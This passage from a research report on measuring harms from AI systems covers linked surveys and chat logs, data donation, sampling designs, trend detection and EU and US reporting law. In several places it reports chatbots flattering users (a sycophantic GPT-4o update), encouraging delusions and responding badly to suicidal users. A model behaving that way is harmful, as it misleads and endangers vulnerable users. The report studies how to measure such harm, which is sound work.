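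In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that 51 per cent of users had a bad experience each week, that 1 per cent of them reported it, and that 2 per cent of those who reported it got the content taken down. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience, 5,100 would report it and about 100 would get the content removed. The 51 per cent seems to come from the survey that counted ads and crashes, so people probably report serious harms more often than this suggests. Even so, a company that relied on reports would miss most of its users' bad experiences.

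Company researchers first told Bejar that 24.4 per cent of surveyed users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, then revised the figure to 13 per cent. The first figure had the wrong denominator, which included only users who had reported at least one bad experience. According to the slides, that group made up 54.1 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds, and 24.4 per cent of 54.1 per cent is 13.2 per cent, consistent with the revised figure. The survey asked for age last, so the company knew the ages of only the 67.5 per cent of respondents who finished.

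### ChatGPT users' answers and their conversations

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab applied the same idea to a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud. The power users had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the control group was a random selection of its other users. In November 2024, a pop-up on the ChatGPT website offered both groups an 11-question survey. OpenAI linked each of the 4,076 responses (1,743 from power users and 2,333 from the control group) to an internal user identifier.

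The two groups gave broadly similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say they would be upset if its voice or personality changed. The groups differed more in their chat logs. Automated classifiers searched the conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking comfort or the chatbot calling someone "honey", and found some of them more than twice as often among power users. Most power users rarely or never triggered a given classifier, but a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations.

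Phang and colleagues then checked whether the classifiers' results matched the survey answers. Users who called ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which they showed affection, sought support or attributed human qualities to it. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real, but it comes from only about 400 people. For privacy reasons, the researchers linked individual answers to conversations only for power users, and they kept only users with more than 80 per cent of their conversations in English. The results are averages for each answer, so they don't show how often a classifier would have identified a user who called ChatGPT a friend.

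The sample was also self-selected, and it excluded anyone who never opened the website, because the survey pop-up appeared only there. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed some people who used it often.

None of the 11 questions was directly about harm. The closest were about whether people would be upset to lose access to ChatGPT and whether using it had changed their desire to interact with other people. The study therefore supports using classifiers to find attachment, which may or may not be harmful. In a similar survey, researchers could ask people whether anything a chatbot told them had led them to stop taking a medicine or break off a relationship.

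A separate randomised trial followed 981 people using ChatGPT for 28 days. By the end, the heaviest users reported more emotional dependence and less contact with others. The trial did not randomise how much people used ChatGPT, so it can't show that heavy use was the cause.

### Conversations that users donate

Researchers who can't get a company's cooperation can ask users to donate their platform records, a method called data donation. The researchers can then ask whatever questions they like, but they only get data from people willing to donate.

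*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, paid them $4 for the survey and offered another $20 for their chat histories. The 237 participants (21 per cent) who donated their histories provided 464,687 messages.

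The chats showed more companionship than people reported. Only 11.8 per cent of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 92.9 per cent of donors had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. One conversation is a low threshold, since donors shared about 20 sessions each on average, and some of the companionship was role play. The paper also gives 47.8 per cent as the share of people with such a conversation among those who named a different main purpose. The 92.9 and 47.8 per cent figures can't both be right if most donors, like most respondents, named a different main purpose.

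Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, whether the researchers measured that use from the survey or from the chats. Unhappy people may seek out chatbot companions, or the companions may make people unhappier, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The two sources gave different results for intensity, a score that combines time spent, the number of chatbots someone confides in and emotional connection. More intense users had higher well-being in the full survey, but the analysis that used the donated chats found no clear relationship.

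Part of that difference could come from who donated, but the paper is inconsistent about this. According to the text, donors had higher interaction intensity. The table cited there gives a coefficient of −0.57 (95 per cent interval −0.75 to −0.38), which means that each one-point rise in intensity went with about 43 per cent lower odds of donating, with the other characteristics held constant. The table's caption also describes more intense users as less likely to donate, so the sentence in the text is probably a slip. People with lower well-being and those who disclosed more to chatbots were more likely to donate.

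Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, but it probably corrects little. Its equation for who donates includes only length of use, gender, age and relationship status. It omits intensity and self-disclosure, two of the strongest predictors in the table. The same four variables also appear in the equation for well-being, so the model has no variable that affects only donation, such as a randomly varied payment.

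Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected longer histories. They paid 300 Prolific workers to request their ChatGPT data and donate the conversations, about 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026. Most of them took place before the donors knew researchers would see them, so the study affected what people wrote less than live recording would have. Donors also filled in a survey, in which 45 per cent said they used ChatGPT for medical advice.

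Donors followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about where to take the conversation in about 11 per cent of conversations at the start of the period and almost 50 per cent by the end. A questionnaire could not have measured this change. But the donors don't represent ChatGPT's users. Each had to have at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and only four were 65 or older. Someone who tried ChatGPT during a crisis, had a bad experience and deleted the account after a week could not have qualified.

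Donated logs can also help establish the order of events. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González describes a study planned by the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom, like the frequent showers that a patient of Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists involved, takes when becoming manic. Dated records could show whether the heavy use began before or after a patient stopped sleeping, but even if the use came first, that would not prove that the chatbot caused the illness. The study could not estimate prevalence because everyone in it would already be a patient.

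### What donors delete

Donation tools often let people remove records before sending them. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* measured how often German users of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube do so. Of the 2,318 users asked for their data, 297 (12.8 per cent) donated, and 40 of those donors (13.5 per cent) deleted something first.

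On Facebook, the people who deleted records removed an average of 80 per cent of the entries in each category they deleted from, such as their list of friends. On YouTube, the average was about 26 per cent. They tended to remove things that a stranger could read at a glance, including searches, comments and usernames. Nobody deleted TikTok viewing histories, which contain only links and times.

A chatbot history is almost entirely readable text, so donors may delete more of it. Suppose 1,000 people donate, 20 of them have conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a delusion, and 135 donors (13.5 per cent) delete their most embarrassing conversations. Researchers lose about three cases if the 20 are no more likely to delete than anyone else, but could lose all 20 if they are much more likely to.

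Researchers could reduce the damage while still letting donors delete records. The donation software could count the deleted conversations and record their dates. With the donor's permission, it could also run a classifier on the donor's computer before any deletion and send only the resulting category. Trust may help too, since only three people in the German study deleted records both times they donated. But 68 per cent of first-round donors did not donate again six months later, and the wary donors may have been among them.

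### Surveying flagged and unflagged users

A company with a classifier could survey random samples of both flagged and unflagged users to estimate how many users were harmed. This method, called two-phase sampling, works like the sampling of high- and low-scoring conversations, except that the company surveys users instead of having experts read what they wrote.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and its classifier flags 1,000 of them:

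| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Surveyed | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmed, among those surveyed | 100 (20%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| Estimated number harmed | 200 | 999 |
| 95% range | 175–225 | 320–2,330 |

An estimated 1,200 users were harmed, and the classifier flagged only about 200 of them, a sensitivity of 17 per cent. It also flagged about 800 users who were not harmed. The number flagged happens to be close to the number harmed, but they are mostly different people. The company could not have learned the classifier's sensitivity from its logs.

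Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the five unflagged cases, each of which represents about 200 people. In this example, the design is hardly more precise than surveying 5,500 users at random, because the classifier misses most of the harm. If the rate among unflagged users stayed at 0.1 per cent, surveying 50,000 of them instead of 5,000 would narrow the range for this group to about 740 to 1,320 people. The company could also oversample heavy users within the group.

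A few careless answers could badly distort the estimate. If all five unflagged cases were mistakes, the true total would be about 200. With linked records, clinicians could check these cases by interviewing the five respondents and, with their permission, reading the relevant conversations.

Refusals can also bias the estimate. If the odds of answering were half as high for harmed people as for others in their group, the true total would be about 2,300. Unlike most survey organisations, the company could compare the habits of people who did and didn't answer, such as how often they had late-night conversations, and weight the answers accordingly.

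A pop-up survey would miss people who have stopped using the chatbot, perhaps because it harmed them. The company should therefore sample from everyone who was active in some past month and contact them by email as well, though the survey would still miss people who have died.

### Consent and privacy

People may be willing to answer a survey but not to have anyone read their conversations. Researchers can ask for the two permissions separately and then check whether people who refuse to have their conversations linked to their answers report more harm. Phang and colleagues obtained explicit consent for individual analysis in their trial. For their platform study, they relied on OpenAI's data usage policy and on automated classifiers. No person read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the categories the classifiers assigned. This protected users' privacy strongly, but it also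 prevented the researchers from finding out why a user who called ChatGPT a friend in the survey showed no sign of it in conversation.

A chat history can identify its donor even without a name attached. Karnam and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they did not collect the file containing donors' names and email addresses. They store the data on secure servers and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. They labelled the conversations with an OpenAI model, reasoning that the donors had already disclosed them to OpenAI's models. Zhang and colleagues were more cautious and first summarised the chats with a model on their own servers. In both studies, the histories may also describe a donor's partner or child, who did not consent.

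A survey invitation can do harm. Someone who believes that a chatbot is sending them secret messages should not receive an email saying that the company has singled out their conversations. Flagged and unflagged users should therefore get the same invitation, and the researchers need a plan for responding to anyone who reports being in danger.

### Who controls the questions and the results

A company that runs its own survey decides what to ask and whether anyone else sees the answers. Claims Journal (2026) reports that nearly one in five Instagram users aged 13 to 15 told Meta they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images. Meta collected those answers in 2021, and the public learned of them from a court filing in 2026. In a deposition, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the company does not generally share survey results and called self-reports "notoriously problematic". Self-reports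 do have problems, but a company that holds the logs is better placed than most organisations to check them.

A company can also reinterpret its findings after they become public. Facebook added notes to a leaked slide deck about teenagers on Instagram. In one note, it said the research was not designed to measure prevalence, contrary to the objectives stated on the slide.

US states have accused Meta in lawsuits of publishing only flattering numbers. The State of Tennessee alleges that the company publicised low rates of rule-breaking content to make Instagram look safe. Social Media Today describes a complaint from 33 states, which contrasts Meta's figure of 10 or 11 hate-speech views per 10,000 with an internal survey in which 19.3 per cent of Instagram users had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. As with bullying, the gap does not prove that either number is false, but readers could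 have judged for themselves if Meta had published both.

Secure access for outside researchers would reduce this control. It could work like this:

1. The researchers and the company agree in advance on the questions, the sample and a date for publishing the results.
2. The company draws the sample, gives each person a random code and sends the invitations.
3. An independent survey organisation collects the answers under those codes, so the company never sees them.
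4. For people who consent, the company sends usage records under the same codes to a secure computer system. For everyone else, it supplies only totals.
5. The researchers analyse the linked records there and take out only results that staff have checked for details that could identify someone.

The researchers would still have to trust the company to draw the sample fairly and hand over complete records, so an auditor should be able to inspect the sampling and the records. Bejar rejects the argument that privacy rules out such cooperation and says his team at Facebook regularly gave outside experts access to the data they needed.

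### Rights of access in the European Union

Two EU laws give people outside a company some right to its data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) clearly applies to chatbots. Article 15 lets people obtain the personal data a company holds about them, and donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used this right to get their ChatGPT histories. About half of the donors lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally gives them no such right, so those donors presumably relied on OpenAI letting all its users export their data.

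The right belongs to the user, so researchers still have to persuade people one at a time. The export may also leave out data that researchers need. Karnam and colleagues list files containing conversations, uploads and ratings, but no labels from OpenAI's safety classifiers. The GDPR gives health data extra protection, so a study that links chats to answers about psychosis would usually need explicit consent or another specific legal basis.

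Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, including serious harm to mental well-being. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must be independent of commercial interests. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Instagram is covered, so researchers could in principle ask for the results of a survey like the one from 2021. The law gives access only to data that a company already has and doesn't require it to run a new survey.

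This second right applies only to services that the European Commission has designated. To qualify, a service needs at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and must be either a search engine or an online platform, which spreads its users' content to the public. Private conversations with a chatbot fit neither category well, so the right does not cover chatbots in general. ChatGPT's search feature might count as a search engine, and OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly EU users in 2025. At the end of that year, the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. Even a designation might cover only searches and exclude conversations in which someone comes to believe that the chatbot is alive. The law more clearly covers a chatbot built into a designated platform, such as Grok in X.

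## Tracking change over time

A linked survey, like the earlier methods, estimates harm in a single period. Monitoring means repeating the estimate and working out what changed. This is harder because the system, its users and the definition of harm can all change between measurements. OpenAI altered GPT-4o in April 2025 without renaming it, and the number of weekly ChatGPT users nearly tripled that year. Stein and Dunlop (2024) add in *Safe beyond sale* that a system may perform differently when connected to another tool, such as a web browser.

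New users can change the overall rate of harm even when the risk to each user stays the same. If a chatbot harms 1 in 1,000 of its existing users, and an equal number of more cautious people join, of whom it harms 1 in 4,000, the overall rate falls from 0.1 to about 0.06 per cent, although nobody has become safer. Researchers can remove this effect by calculating the later rate as if the mix of users had stayed the same, provided they recorded who was new.

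### How many respondents a trend requires

Suppose researchers survey two separate random samples and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in prevalence from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Each wave needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

| Change in prevalence | Respondents per wave |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% to 2.4% | 21,100 |
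| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% to 0.12% | 431,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |

Detecting a doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent takes 23,500 people in each wave because only about 24 of them would report the harm in the first wave and 47 in the second. The Crime Survey for England and Wales is one of the few surveys large enough. Even with samples this large, surveys would miss one real change in five.

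Interviewing the same people twice helps if the harm lasts. In the first row of the table, about 580 people would be enough if three-quarters of those affected in the first wave were still affected in the second. But a fixed panel doesn't include anyone who starts using the chatbot later, and its worst-affected members may drop out.

False alarms also become more likely as an agency tracks more harms. If it tracks 20 unrelated harms, none of which has changed, it has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" change between two waves.

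### When a bias cancels

A biased method can still measure a trend correctly if the bias stays the same. A survey that always misses half the victims will show a rise from 1 to 2 per cent when the true rise is from 2 to 4 per cent. The survey correctly shows that the rate doubled, but it understates the increase in percentage points.

False positives have the opposite effect. They barely change the measured increase in percentage points but make the relative increase look much smaller. In the earlier example of an online survey in which 3 per cent of respondents answer at random, a true rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would appear as a rise from 1.60 to 1.69 per cent, so a doubling would look like an increase of 6 per cent. Detecting it would take about 270,000 respondents per wave instead of 23,500. If the share of respondents answering at random grew from 3 to 4 per cent while the harm stayed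 at 0.1 per cent, the estimate would rise from 1.6 to 2.1 per cent, about five times the increase that a real doubling would cause.

Volunteered reports have the same weakness, since publicity can raise the number of reports without any change in harm. Researchers can check for this by asking harmed people in a random survey whether they reported it. To detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in the share who reported, each wave of the survey needs about 200 victims. For a harm that affects 2 per cent of people, that means nearly 10,000 respondents per wave.

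When a company replaces its classifier or rewrites its definition, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a month or two. If the new version flags 1.4 times as many users in that period, analysts can multiply the earlier figures by 1.4 before comparing them with the new ones. They have to assume that the ratio was the same in earlier months.

### Repeated measurement at chosen sites

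Epidemiologists often follow a trend by repeating the same measurement at a fixed set of places, a method called sentinel surveillance. In the United States, a network of clinics reports each week how many patients it saw and how many had a fever with a cough or sore throat. A rise in that share is an early sign of a flu season, even though most people with flu never visit those clinics.

Psychiatric clinics could do something similar by asking every new patient the same few questions about chatbots and recording how many patients they asked. This would avoid a problem with the Danish hospital notes, where a rise in cases partly reflected growing awareness among staff. It would also need far fewer people than a general survey, because the harm is more common among psychiatric patients. If a chatbot had worsened the delusions of 2 per cent of new patients and that share doubled, 20 clinics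 with 57 new patients each per period would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. For deepfakes, a fixed group of schools could give all their pupils the same anonymous questionnaire every term.

The results would describe those sites and could be a poor guide to the national level. Many African countries once tracked HIV by testing pregnant women at selected clinics, and later household surveys tended to find a lower prevalence. The sites can also change. A clinic that becomes known for treating AI-related delusions will attract more patients with them, so the share of its patients who have them will rise even if the national rate is flat. Researchers who choose schools because they had many deepfake cases last year will probably see a fall this year, since some of those schools had an unusually bad year.

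### Active monitoring of medicines

Drug regulators no longer rely only on doctors and patients to report side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also searches the records of many millions of patients through its Sentinel System, which it began to develop in 2008. Despite the name, this is different from measuring at a few chosen sites. A typical study runs as follows:

1. Health insurers and hospital groups convert their records to a common format and keep them on their own computers.
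2. The FDA defines a question, such as how many new users of drug X went into hospital with liver injury within 90 days, compared with new users of another drug for the same condition.
3. Each organisation runs the same program on its records and returns mainly totals.
4. The FDA combines the results, adjusting for differences between the two groups of patients.

The records show how many people took each drug, so the FDA can calculate a rate. A case counts even if nobody suspected the drug. Analysts can repeat the search as new records arrive, but they use a stricter threshold because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm.

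An AI equivalent would need a record of exposure as good as a pharmacy's, which gives the drug, the dose and the date. A chatbot record would give the product, the version and how much each person used it. The AI equivalent would also need data on outcomes from outside the company, such as hospital admissions, and a secure way to match them to the usage records. The comparison group could be people who had started using a different chatbot.

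No single organisation holds all of this. Stein and Dunlop describe the relevant information as scattered among cloud hosts, application developers, users and people who don't use a system but are affected by it, and say that even developers have only part of it. Companies in other industries routinely share such data. For example, the UK's Office for National Statistics receives anonymised payment data from card providers.

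Systems that institutions use to make decisions about people would be easier to monitor than chatbots. An unemployment agency has a record of each person its software flagged for fraud, the date, and whether anyone later reversed the finding. Agencies that use the same vendor's software could run the same program on their own files and publish the share of findings reversed. They would also have to review a random sample of the cases that nobody appealed, because appeals in Michigan revealed only a small part of the errors there.

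### Model updates as natural experiments

A change in a system can show whether the system was causing harm, if researchers can work out what would have happened without the change. When everyone receives an update on the same day, researchers can only compare the trends before and after it, and anything else that happened around then could explain the difference. For example, the flattering version of GPT-4o arrived in the same month as ChatGPT's new memory feature.

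A staggered release provides a comparison group. Suppose a company introduces a safeguard in one country three months before another, and surveys users in both about harm. The figures here are cases per 100,000 users:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Country with the safeguard | 40 | 30 |
| Country still waiting | 50 | 45 |

The rate fell by 10 in the first country and by 5 in the second, so the safeguard seems to have prevented 5 cases per 100,000 users. This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that without the safeguard, both rates would have fallen by the same amount. If they would instead have fallen by the same percentage, the first country's rate would have dropped to 36 without the safeguard, and the estimate becomes 6 cases per 100,000. Several earlier measurements would help show which assumption fits better.

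Releasing the update to randomly chosen accounts first requires neither assumption. A company with a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT could detect quite small effects this way. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 0.07 to 0.06 per cent in the share of users flagged for possible psychosis or mania, it would need two groups of about a million accounts, each equal to one in 800 of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025.

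But a safeguard can reduce the number of flags without reducing harm. If the updated chatbot keeps directing people to a helpline, some may stop confiding in it or move to a competitor that agrees with them, so the company should also survey both groups, including people who have left. An update can itself cause harm, as the grief on Reddit over the loss of GPT-4o showed.

Researchers can also compare hospitals or employers that adopted a system at different times, but an organisation that already has the system is a poor comparison for one that has just adopted it. Suppose a tool causes two extra errors per 1,000 patients in its first year of use and four in its second. Hospital A adopts it in 2025 and hospital B in 2026. During 2026, errors per 1,000 patients rise by two at both hospitals, so comparing them would wrongly show no effect at B. Comparing B with a hospital that had not yet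 adopted the tool would correctly show an increase of two.

### A framework for classifying trends

Researchers outside the companies rarely have such data. Mengesha and colleagues try to identify a trend from public sources instead. Their framework starts with their SORT question template, named for its four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe.

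The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by estimates pieced together from partial sources, then by experts' judgements. If experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give an estimate. Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weakest estimate behind it.

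Comparing the growth of harm with the growth of exposure gives one of four labels:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The fifth label is "unclassifiable", for cases where the analyst can't estimate one of the trends or reliably tell it from no change. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams both received this label, partly because attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues consider this a useful finding because it shows where more data is needed.

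For their chatbot case, Mengesha and colleagues counted conversations in which a chatbot responded badly to a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They started with incident databases, but the results were confusing. Matching entries in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after removing duplicates and general stories, they were left with one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. Harms counted from the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two entries described whole groups of users or chatbots.

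They therefore built their main estimate from other figures:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. Scaling by the US share of its users and by its share of chatbot web traffic gives about 34 million and 243 million weekly US users of all chatbots.
2. Applying OpenAI's weekly figure for suicide risk, 0.15 per cent of users, to every week gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
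3. OpenAI's tests imply that the default model replied badly about 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent after that. This gives about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell by a little under half. The label is therefore "mitigating", even though the total number of bad conversations rose. To allow for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Their simulation gave weights of 59 per cent to "mitigating", 32 per cent to "unclassifiable" and 10 per cent to "escalating". Applying the rule as they describe it to the same inputs gives weights closer to 82, 4 and 14 per cent, so the published weights may include a further adjustment.

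Some errors in these inputs don't affect the trend. OpenAI tested its models on especially difficult conversations, so the true failure rates are probably lower. If they were a tenth as high throughout, both harm totals would shrink to a tenth and the trend would be the same. Other errors could distort the trend. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80 to 60 per cent over the two years. If competitors' chatbots failed twice as often as ChatGPT, that shift alone would have raised the average failure rate by about 17 per cent, and an estimate based only on ChatGPT would miss the increase. The 0.15 per cent figure also comes from October 2025 alone, so the threefold growth in exposure reflects only growth in the number of users.

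Annual totals don't show changes within 2025. If the number of users grew steadily, the same inputs imply that bad conversations peaked at roughly 640,000 in July and fell to about 130,000 in December, close to the level of January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period. Monthly figures would have shown both the rise and the apparent effect of GPT-5's release in August.

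### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places two monitoring duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, policing and deciding on benefits. The first, in the European Commission's *Article 72*, requires a provider to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that the system still complies with the Act.

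The second duty is to report serious incidents to national authorities, or to the Commission's AI Office for some systems. Serious incidents include serious harm to physical or mental health, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a general deadline of 15 days after the company becomes aware of an incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

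Neither duty has much practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73 themselves, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reports. But the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained, when the delay was still a proposal, that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, so the Act's other duties for high-risk systems apply to nobody before then. Its example was a different article, but the same reasoning covers Articles 72 and 73. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's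 central bank, Latvijas Banka, also gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting.

Even then, many older systems will be exempt. The regulation does not cover those already on the market before the rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

General-purpose chatbots mostly fall under separate rules for the models behind them. The European Commission lists these rules as applicable since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and an accompanying code of practice calls for monitoring after release. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither the code nor Article 72 specifies how to analyse the data, and nobody has to combine or publish the incident reports.

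US state rules are narrower. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's frontier AI law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a handful of developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, calls for reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). As enacted, it requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That number could rise because more users are in danger, because the chatbot has more users, or because it has become better at detecting danger.

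None of these laws requires a company to calculate a rate of harm, supply a denominator or contact people who were affected without using the system. Article 73 covers harm to such people, but only once the company knows about it and has found at least a reasonable likelihood that its system was the cause. A biased hiring tool might never trigger a report, because nobody can identify the applicants it wrongly rejected.

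The Commission could ask providers for more data in its guidance on monitoring plans, due by 2 September 2027. A template could include the number of people a system assessed, the number harmed under a fixed definition, and the same figures for the previous year. However, the 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template, so providers could omit these figures.
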